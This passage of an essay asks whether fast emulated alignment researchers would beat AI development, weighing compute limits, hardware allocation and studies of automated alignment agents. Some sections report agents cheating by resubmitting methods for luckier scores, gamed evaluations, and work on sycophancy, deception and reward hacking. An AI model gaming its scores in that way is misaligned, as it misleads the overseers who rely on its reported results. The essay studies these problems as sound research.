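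AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, give a more direct comparison because they can already be copied. Developers now build teams of them and can run as many as they can pay for. *SquidAgent* (2026) reports that parallel teams often fail to deliver the expected speed-up and can be slower than a single agent working through the tasks in order. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that larger teams did steadily better on a fixed set of programming exercises, reaching 89 per cent with five agents. Teams behaved differently on tasks that required sustained interaction with an environment, where the effort of coordinating and the spread of errors mattered most. The paper describes a "coordination tax", which arises because each agent has to compress what it knows into messages to the others.

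Racing several attempts at the same task helped moderately. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), three teams of AI agents followed different plans in parallel on GAIA, a test of multi-step questions for AI assistants, and the system stopped when one team finished. This approach was 1.6 to 1.8 times faster than a single team and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. When the system instead waited for all three teams and combined their answers, it solved nine more tasks out of 165, but was generally slower than one team and cost about three times as much. This resembles Soares's model, in which extra workers find better paths but don't shorten the path they are on.

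Emulated researchers would face the coordination tax too. Two copies start with the same knowledge, but after a year of separate work they would have to explain their work to each other in words, as colleagues do. However, the evidence for this tax comes from language models working on tasks of minutes or hours, and they may coordinate worse than people who have spent decades learning to work together.

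### How long hard problems take to solve

Mathematics is done almost entirely by thought, and there are records of how long its problems stay open. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal recorded when conjectures that appear on Wikipedia were proposed and when, if ever, they were resolved. The share still open falls exponentially with a half-life of 117 years, which implies that a conjecture has about a 14 per cent chance of being settled within Soares's 25 years. Bergal cautions that old conjectures may be remembered mainly because they were solved, that hard ones are more famous, and that there are few data points at the oldest ages.

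On an exponential curve, a conjecture has the same chance of being solved each year, about 0.6 per cent, however long it has stood. If a typical proof required a chain of steps of some fixed length, we would expect few solutions in the early decades and then many. A constant chance looks more like waiting for somebody to have the right idea, which extra people could help with. But a mixture of chains of very different lengths could produce the same curve, and Bergal's data cannot be used to tell these explanations apart.

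The age of a conjecture when it is settled is only an upper limit on the length of the chain of thought it needed, because most conjectures spend most of their lives with nobody working on them. Recent results from AI suggest that the chain can be much shorter. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that after one such result, on the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, related techniques solved other important problems within a few days. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten further advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers twice saw a model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

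In these cases, somebody had already stated the problem precisely. According to Soares, alignment researchers still lack the concepts to do that. Physics World notes that posing problems takes a broader range of skills than solving them, and that some solutions require mathematicians to invent new structures first. Its example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which went unproved for more than three centuries until Andrew Wiles developed the tools needed to prove it. Wiles worked on it for about seven years, mostly in private. This is the sort of retreat Soares has in mind, and a fast emulation would get through it in days. But Wiles also built on several decades of other people's mathematics, much of it created for different purposes. An emulated team could fit decades like those into a few weeks, provided that it included the people who would have had those other ideas.

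## Whether limited computing power would slow AI development more than alignment

To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Andrew Wiles needed little besides time to think. Building a powerful AI system also takes a great deal of computing, and chips would not run faster just because the researchers did. If AI developers spend most of their time waiting for computers and alignment researchers spend most of theirs thinking, then running both groups at 1,000 times human speed would accelerate alignment more than the development of dangerous AI.

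### Why computers would seem slower

Salamon counts "subjectively slower computers" among the technical advantages of emulation. A cluster of chips that performs 10²⁰ operations a second performs about 3.2 × 10²⁷ a year. Researchers at human speed would get all of those operations in each year of their lives. Researchers at 1,000 times human speed would live through 1,000 years in the same period, so they would get a thousandth as many operations in each year they experience. A twelve-hour computing job would seem to them to take about 16 months.

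Better hardware would also take longer to arrive from an emulation's perspective. If computers double in speed every two years, a person with a thirty-year career sees fifteen doublings, which make computers some 33,000 times faster. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 2,000 subjective years for a single doubling. The world's total AI computing power doubles faster, roughly every seven months, because manufacturers also make more chips, but the emulation would still wait almost 600 subjective years for each doubling.

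AI developers have relied heavily on growth in computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For emulated developers running a thousand times faster than humans, the same growth would be about 0.15 per cent per subjective year, so they could no longer count on larger models to bring improvement each year.

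Salamon thinks this would help with safety. Emulations speed up as computers do, so computers never get faster relative to them, which makes it easier for them to keep track of the AI programs they experiment with. Suppose a project trains an experimental model for a week and saves a copy every hour. Human safety researchers would have an hour to examine each copy before the next one appeared, while emulated researchers would have six weeks of subjective time.

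In the formula T = W/s + E, computing time is part of E, the waiting that faster researchers do not shorten. Slow computers delay an alignment experiment by the same factor as a capabilities experiment of the same size. They would slow AI development more than alignment only if alignment needs less computing.

### Work that gains from extra time

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the writer Gwern sorts tasks by how much they gain from extra time. The example is a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* where people live for a year while one day passes outside. Nobody can leave or send a message until the year is over. Gwern finds surprisingly few real-world uses for such a room.

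A team of programmers could go in and clear a year's backlog of faults in a phone's software, but when they came out a day later, other people would still have to review the changes, test them on real phones and send them to customers. A medical researcher could read papers in the room, but could not run a drug trial, because the patients are outside, or write to an author for a figure missing from a paper. Mathematicians could work well inside, but they are rarely in enough of a hurry to spend a year shut in. The best customers would be people competing against a deadline with everything they need on a hard drive, such as a hedge fund's analysts.

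Gwern also doubts that isolation is good for scholarship, because people criticise others' ideas better than their own. Gwern thinks a group of academics shut away for a thousand years would almost certainly waste their time.

Emulations would avoid most of these drawbacks. They could write to people outside and, while waiting for replies that seemed slow, switch to another task or slow themselves to human speed. They would rely on power stations and chip factories in the outside world instead of carrying a year's supplies, and would not have to give up their best years to study. Gwern concludes that emulations could make good use of their speed, and that sceptics are picturing people locked in the room instead.

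Computing is an exception, because people in the room would be better off than emulations. Servers taken into the room do a year of computing in one outside day, and Gwern suggests using the room for long calculations whose steps must run in sequence. An emulation's servers stay in ordinary time. AI developers in the room could train a model for six months and bring it out the next morning, while emulated developers would have to wait six calendar months. Because the room speeds up computing and thought together, it would not change whether alignment or dangerous AI comes first, but emulation could, since it speeds up only thought.

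### What AI researchers expected

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies of every employee joined their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times faster. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour. Computing for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional hardware of their own.

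The researchers guessed that AI progress would go between 2 and 20 times faster.

| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Would take, with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | under 4 months | 10 |
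| 4 | 10 years | 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run. One reported that jobs were already waiting for chips, so extra workers would not help much. Another listed many possible sources of improvement, such as a model's design and its training data, but noted that testing each idea would still take computing power. The researchers disagreed about whether progress would slow down or speed up. One expected the company to use up the easy gains and then need more computing power for each further step. Another expected a new approach as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to appear within three to ten years, and thought that abundant labour would help people find it sooner.

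Emulated researchers can get more from the same computing power by thinking more about each experiment. Copies with plenty of time could remove subtle mistakes before a run starts, including testing the wrong question. They could watch each run and stop it once its result was clear, choose the experiments likely to teach the most, and try ideas on small models first. Estimates of the benefit varied widely. One researcher thought that experiments without bugs would take 5 per cent less time, while two others expected them to go two to five times faster. Guesses about the gains from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5 per cent to tenfold.

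Experiments on small models can mislead. One researcher observed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-3 and GPT-4. A team with only small models might have dropped the method. Because the method is used to make models behave as people want, the example suggests that some alignment work needs large models too.

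Amdahl's law converts these guesses into the shares of research spent thinking and waiting. If 900 times the labour makes research only twice as fast, thinking takes up about half of it. If research goes 20 times faster, thinking takes up about 95 per cent. In the earlier example, where alignment needs 40 years at human speed and dangerous AI needs 30, alignment comes first if thinking exceeds 62.5 per cent of alignment research in the slow case and about 96 per cent in the fast one. The fast case therefore leaves alignment researchers much less room for experiments, at most about 4 per cent of their work.

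Forethought found its interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks they represent people who expect fast progress. The interviews also predate most of today's experience with AI agents. The scenario favored the copies by giving them separate hardware, while emulated researchers would probably share chips with the experiments. The questions were only about capabilities, and nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers the same thing, so the interviews give only one side of the comparison.

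### Whether thought can replace computing

Economists describe how easily one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it for AI research. They combine research computing K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

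Here γ is the weight of computing. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing, and effort keeps growing as a laboratory adds researchers. If σ is below 1, both are needed, and with a fixed amount of computing, effort cannot rise above a ceiling no matter how many researchers the laboratory adds. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with γ as the share of time spent waiting.

Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As wages rose and chips became cheaper, the companies bought far more computing per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would make labour and computing good substitutes.

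A second model assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest AI model. Leading models grew so quickly over the decade that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the same data give σ = −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thought would add nothing unless the number of large experiments rose with it.

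The table shows what these values imply for a laboratory with 1,000 times as much thinking and the same computing power. For illustration, it gives thinking and computing power equal weight.

| Value of σ | Where it comes from | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu's first model | 330 times |
| 1 | The boundary between the two cases | 32 times |
| 0.89 | Their first model with computing prices worked out differently | 16 times |
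| 0.5 | Amdahl's law with half the time spent waiting | 2 times |
| 0 | Their second model, rounded to zero | no increase |

On the same assumption, the interviewees' range of 2 to 20 corresponds to σ between about 0.5 and just over 0.9. These values lie between the two estimates, in the range where computing sets a limit.

The data can't show which model is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody had figures on research computing for most of them, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10 per cent. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ are unaffected. If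 the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

The 0.89 in the table also matters more than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe it as qualitatively similar to their main result, but their main result is above 1, and below 1 labour can no longer make up for a lack of computing.

Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and others, call their own findings inconclusive. They propose an experiment in which AI companies would give teams random amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. Asking managers of alignment teams as well would test whether γ is smaller for alignment. At σ = 0.5 and 1,000 times human speed, research would go about ten times faster if γ is 0.1 and twice as fast if γ is 0.5.

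### What AI companies have seen so far

AI companies are already adding large amounts of machine labour to their own research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes how Anthropic measures this. Its staff divided the company's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic has published only total shares, not the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the work its model Claude has taken over.

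Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a large majority of Anthropic's production code. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the pace had doubled. These claims are compatible because writing code is only part of research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster.

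The growth in the amount of code is more dramatic. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the number of lines each engineer adds to its software per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the constraint is now the time people take to review Claude's code, which the company itself recognises as an example of Amdahl's law.

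Fast emulations would remove the limit set by human reviewers, because an emulated engineer could review code as quickly as an AI wrote it. Anthropic's experience therefore does not show that computing power is the limit, though a shortage could appear once review was fast enough. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has considered a future in which energy and chip shortages stall AI progress, and thinks it unlikely because it has seen no sign of the trend flattening.

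Economists have also tried to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported being four times as productive with AI. That is about 9 per cent a point, below the threshold, though the effect seems to be growing.

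The fourfold figure comes from asking engineers how much faster they feel, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Tadepalli's conclusion is less definite. He simulated AI progress 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and it accelerated on its own in 49 per cent of the simulations. He warns against reading that figure as a probability. His model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing their experiments use, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

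### The same hardware could train AI

The argument so far treats computing power as fixed while the researchers speed up. But speeding them up requires more hardware, which can also train AI.

Suppose a project runs 100 emulations at 1,000 times human speed. At the least demanding plausible level of detail, each emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations a second to run at human speed, so the project needs 10²³ operations a second in total. If it switched this hardware to AI training, it could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025, in 83 minutes. That is 58 days of subjective time at the emulations' speed.

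Running the emulations faster would not make those 58 days longer. To double their speed, the project has to double its hardware, and twice the hardware trains the model in half the time.

Let c be the computing that one emulation needs at human speed, N the number of emulations and s their speed-up factor. If a project has hardware H and uses a share x of it to run emulations, then Ncs = xH. The remaining hardware, (1 − x)H, serves Ns seconds of thought every second. For each second of an emulation's thought, the project can therefore spend

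c(1 − x)/x

operations on experiments and training. The speed of the emulations, their number and the size of the project have all dropped out. How slow computers seem depends only on how much computing an emulation needs and how the owner divides the hardware.

For comparison, a company with a million H100 chips and 1,000 human researchers has about 10¹⁸ operations a second for each researcher. A project that split its hardware evenly between emulations and experiments would have the same amount for each second of an emulation's thought, so computers would seem as fast to the emulations as they do to the company's researchers. The table shows how the wait for the same training run depends on how the hardware is divided, for 100 emulations at 1,000 times human speed.

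| Share of hardware that runs emulations | Subjective wait for the run | Calendar time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 days | 9 minutes |
| 50% | 58 days | 83 minutes |
| 90% | 17 months | 12.5 hours |
| 99% | 16 years | 6 days |
| 99.9% | 158 years | 58 days |

Computing power becomes a serious obstacle only if the project devotes nearly all its hardware to running emulations. The result also depends on how much computing an emulation needs. If each needs 10²² operations a second, a project that divides its hardware equally can finish the run in eight subjective minutes. If engineers could run an emulation on 10¹⁶, the same run would take 16 subjective years. Slow computers would therefore hold back AI development only if emulations needed little computing.

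Alignment research by emulations would also need computing power. Running one emulation for one subjective year takes about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations at the least demanding level, so the training run uses as much computing as 16 researcher-years. A hundred researchers working for the 4,000 years in Salamon's example would use enough computing for about 25,000 such runs. If computing is scarce, alignment research by fast emulations is one of the most demanding ways to use it.

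One weakness of this objection is that all the AI chips in the world in early 2026 could together perform only about a seventh of the 10²³ operations a second needed to run 100 such emulations. At the recent rate of growth, the total would reach that level in about a year and a half, but a single project would need all of the world's AI chips.

The 83 minutes is also a minimum. Chips rarely reach their peak speed. A training run adjusts the model in many steps, each starting from the result of the last, and beyond some point extra chips do little to shorten a step. The emulations would also need to prepare the data, find mistakes and test the finished model.

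The project might also use chips designed for emulation that are bad at training AI. A chip that copies the irregular wiring of a brain might not handle the large, uniform calculations of AI training well, which would make it harder to switch the hardware from one use to the other. It is unclear whether such chips will exist, since the emulations might run on the processors that AI companies already buy.

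### How much computing dangerous AI would need

Suppose that dangerous AI would take 10³⁰ operations to train with today's methods, an invented figure, and that a project has hardware that performs 10²² a second. The training run would take a little over three years, which would give alignment researchers running at 1,000 times human speed about 3,200 subjective years. But developers can make do with less computing if they find better algorithms, and finding them is partly a matter of thought.

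The emulated AI developers could first spend ten subjective years improving their algorithms, which would take under four days of real time. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. If the emulations kept up that rate in subjective time, ten years of improvements would shorten the run from three years to 28 minutes.

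The gain from better algorithms may well be much smaller, because past improvements came while computing was growing, and some may only help in larger runs. Tadepalli describes a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. Algorithms became about 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest came from changes whose benefits depend on the size of the run. If algorithms improved only at the scale-independent rate, ten years of improvements would cut the three-year run to about 15 months, which would still give alignment researchers almost 1,300 subjective years.

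These two rates give a wait of 28 minutes or 15 months. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, and that this disagreement adds more uncertainty to his simulations than all his other inputs combined. The lower rate is probably too pessimistic about emulated developers, who would know how large a run their computing power allowed and could look for changes that help at that size. The higher rate is probably too optimistic, because the people who achieved it could test their ideas in ever larger experiments. It would also be a lot to expect one project's emulations to match ten years of progress by the whole field in four days, especially since the interviewees thought most ideas have to wait for an experiment.

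### Who divides the hardware

If slow computers protect the world only while nearly all the hardware runs emulated researchers, much depends on who allocates the hardware. A company that wanted the most capable AI as soon as possible would divide its chips between running researchers and running experiments so that an extra chip would help equally in either use. If thinking and experiments matter about equally and can partly replace each other, the company would use about half its hardware for each. Computers would then seem about as fast to its emulations as they do to people now.

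A project that cared mostly about alignment could choose differently, for example by running emulations on 99.9 per cent of its chips and leaving the rest for small experiments. Experiments would then be short of computing power only because of the project's own policy, which it could quickly change. Its owners would also have to give up a lot of revenue, since the same chips could train models for sale. One of Forethought's interviewees expected AI companies to use some of their digital workers to earn money for more computing power.

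Nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their hardware. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on how much research computing goes to running AI models that help with research and found none. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share going to its internal coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months, but OpenAI did not publish the starting share. Companies are evidently willing to devote more of their computing to AI help when it becomes useful. However, they have not had to choose between large training runs and AI help on the scale that emulations would require.

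The emulations could also change how the hardware is divided. Gwern suggests they might slow down when they have nothing to do. They could similarly pause during a training run and lend it their own chips. In the project that divides its hardware equally, the run would then take 42 minutes instead of 83, and the researchers would not experience the wait. This would help with alignment experiments, but it would also help a few members of the team train something the others had not agreed to. Human supervisors could miss an 83-minute run during a lunch break, so other emulations, for whom it would last 58 subjective days, would have to watch the hardware.

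A project controls only its own chips. In early 2026, the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power had enough to perform an average of about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second each. At that speed, a rival with ordinary human staff could complete the same training run in under three days. An emulated alignment team running at 1,000 times human speed would have nearly eight subjective years to work before the rival's run finished.

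## Whether alignment can be solved by thinking without experiments on advanced AI

The case for fast emulated researchers depends on their doing most of their work before advanced AI exists, by thinking or by experimenting on small models. If alignment research needs experiments as large as AI developers run, a shortage of computing power slows both groups, and thinking faster gives alignment no advantage. If it needs the advanced system itself, eight subjective years before that system exists are of little use, and alignment can finish only after developers have built something close to dangerous AI.

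Suppose the waiting consists of n experiments on advanced models, each of which takes t calendar time and depends on the one before, and that the researchers also need w years of thought. Let G be the calendar time between the first model advanced enough to learn from and the first dangerous one. The researchers finish in time if

nt + w/s < G

where s is again the speed-up factor. With ten years of thought, month-long experiments and a gap of one year, researchers at human speed would run out of time on the thinking alone. At 1,000 times human speed the thought takes under four days, which leaves room for eleven experiments. If alignment needs twenty, more speed doesn't help.

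### Whether there is anything to learn from yet

People who disagree about the value of theory mostly disagree about n and G. Soares presents the case for waiting in an imagined dialogue, where a conscientious capabilities researcher tells him that alignment is hard because nobody has an artificial mind to study. The researcher plans to build one and stop just before it becomes dangerous.

One commenter defended a weaker version, in which AI has to reach some level before people can learn much from it. People can make sense of most of the visual patterns that units respond to in a deep network trained on a large collection of photographs, but not of those in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Someone who had only the small network could have thought about it for a century without discovering that neural networks can be understood. Another commenter said more bluntly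 that people reason badly from first principles, and that theories without feedback from reality tend to be wildly wrong.

Soares doubts that researchers would have long to study an advanced system, though he doesn't deny that they would learn something from it. His reasons are that several groups often make the same discovery at about the same time, AI researchers publish most of their important ideas and will probably start keeping secrets too late, computer security is poor, and excited people can convince themselves that it is fine to carry on. He therefore expects G in the formula to be a few years at best.

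Others expect even less. One commenter valued each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and building a strong superintelligence at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the whole future. Another replied that doubling it would do harm, because the interval is probably negative. Their example was a superintelligence produced by a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying them and keeping the best. Its makers would be running it before they knew what parts it contained. If the interval is negative, researchers have to rely on theory and what they can learn from weaker systems.

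A defender of Soares's position said that researchers working on the mathematics of alignment hope theorems about simpler, more abstract questions will help people understand how a mind comes to have one goal and not another. Hardly any of these researchers expect to prove that a particular system is safe, the defender said, and a theory of alignment would not have to do that.

The history of physics gives some support to each side. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A fast community of theorists without a laboratory might have gone on refining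 the aether theory for centuries. But the experiment used a beam of light and some mirrors, and a theorist worked out what should replace the aether. Alignment may similarly need small, well-chosen experiments, in which case most of the work would still be thinking.

### What each kind of alignment work needs

Alignment research includes several kinds of work, and a lack of advanced AI holds some of them back much more than others.

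| Kind of work | Computing power | Access to AI systems | What faster researchers would still wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of how minds acquire goals | Almost none | None | Very little, until they want to test it |
| Interpretability | Small compared with training | The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | A model worth studying |
| Behavioural tests | Small for a conversation, larger for long tasks | A working model in realistic surroundings | The length of the longest task |
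| Oversight methods, which help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system | From half an hour on one chip to repeated training of large models | A weaker and a stronger system | Training runs |

Interpretability and short behavioural tests need a trained model, but developers have to train it only once. Running a model on a piece of text takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of training on it. If a developer trained a model on 50 trillion words in a month, researchers could run it on another 50 billion words in about 15 minutes on the same chips. Emulated researchers would therefore wait much longer for the model to be trained than for the results of these tests.

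Longer tasks are different because a model might misbehave only towards the end. If that happens in a three-day project, researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would wait about eight years of their own time to see it. They could watch many copies at once, but they could not test a remedy until they had seen the problem.

Some oversight research needs no advanced AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that an expert can answer and a novice can't. The novice plays the part of a human supervising a superhuman system and answers with the method's help, and the expert then judges whether the answer is right. Today, researchers have to recruit people for such a study and wait for them. Emulated novices and experts could finish it in minutes, so emulation would speed up this type of experiment as much as it speeds up thought.

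### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Nobody can observe emulated researchers at work, but several groups have tested AI agents as researchers. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith notes that emulations would share some advantages of AI labour while keeping human motives. They would also keep human judgement. The time an agent spends waiting for experiments is therefore a fair guide to the waiting an emulation would face, but an agent's mistakes may not be a good guide to the mistakes an emulation would make.

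Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a small version of the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. A weak language model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The score is 0 if the stronger model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

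Each training run took less than two hours because the models were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it applied the method badly. Still, this result is another sign that findings from small models may not carry over to large ones.

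In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*) described an agent that repairs safety faults in language models, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with little human help. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) reported a larger study in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults. For each fault, five agents read the earlier research, proposed training methods, wrote each one up before seeing its result, and shared their scores. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five public tests without making the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

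The best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy, the lowest of the ten faults, 82 per cent for deception, and 96 per cent for reward hacking, the highest. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted. On all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

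For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted 30 ideas and could not revise them after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. On three of the faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on the model's other abilities. Anthropic's own researchers, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

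Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests they needed little guidance on this kind of problem. But they relied heavily on earlier human work. In the runs on sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed one published approach. Without the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, although this comparison is based on single runs. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

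The study gives a rough idea of how much of this work is thinking. If a person spends eight hours on an idea and the test takes half an hour, thinking makes up 94 per cent of the time. In the two-clock example, alignment comes first if thinking makes up more than 62.5 per cent of alignment research when capabilities research is half thinking, or more than about 96 per cent when capabilities research is 95 per cent thinking. This type of alignment work would easily clear the first threshold and narrowly miss the second. If larger experiments took 24 hours each, thinking would make up only a quarter of the time, far below both thresholds, and faster thinking could speed up the research by at most a third.

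Chen and colleagues expect tests to get longer. They could try hundreds of methods because the faults show up at once in small models. Harder faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on something for days, and observing them may take many long runs. They think alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They dropped "reliably" from the title in another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

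Another experiment, by Chen and colleagues, is closer to what an AI company would need. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit. The released model, with all of Anthropic's training, reached 72 per cent. The short calendar time is encouraging, and was possible because nobody had to train a large model from scratch, though an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those 60 hours as nearly seven years. However, the audit covers ten known faults, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement survives further training on other tasks.

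### Research that no benchmark can score

In each of these studies, the agents could use a computer program to check whether an idea had worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research where no program can check this. They took the central question from each of two then-unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, extra money for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

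One question is close to alignment because it concerns the characters a language model can adopt and how well developers can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. Reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Twelve of the project's collaborators had earlier given a median estimate of 30 per cent for the chance of a weak acceptance or better.

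The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers thought their first hypotheses were sensible. But they tested those hypotheses on small, artificial data sets, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours and never started again. Other AI programs reviewed the drafts and kept pointing out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats. On the second question, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

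Both agents finished with more than half their $3,000 unspent, so a lack of computing power did not stop them. A repeat of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although that agent used up its money in just over two days. An emulated copy of Nguyen would have the judgement the agents lacked, but it would still have to wait for experiments, and the original experiments used far more computing than the agents' did.

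Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits its use for AI research. Later in the year, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reported a similar division of labour in designing new AI tests, with people still pivotal in finding ideas. It also found that agents were poor at locating where a piece of work had gamed its score. According to *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team has begun to log its own automated projects for this reason and is sorting the failures by task, measure of success and amount of human input.

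*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that AI systems trained on tasks with checkable answers could become better at capabilities research, so that automated alignment researchers fall behind. Emulations would not have this bias, because they would have the abilities of the people scanned. But they would face the same shortage of feedback as human alignment researchers, and would have much more subjective time to go wrong between experiments.

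### Why a proof is easier to check than an alignment scheme

Mathematics seems to offer emulated alignment researchers some hope, because it needs no laboratory and AI systems made rapid progress in it in 2026. If alignment were like mathematics, an emulated team could do centuries of alignment work in months.

Each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by accepted rules. Checking a proof takes less talent than finding it, and a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid, can do most of the checking. People then have to confirm only that the program checked the theorem they meant. When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers found a gap within months, and he needed about another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. That year was difficult for Wiles, but the error harmed nobody else.

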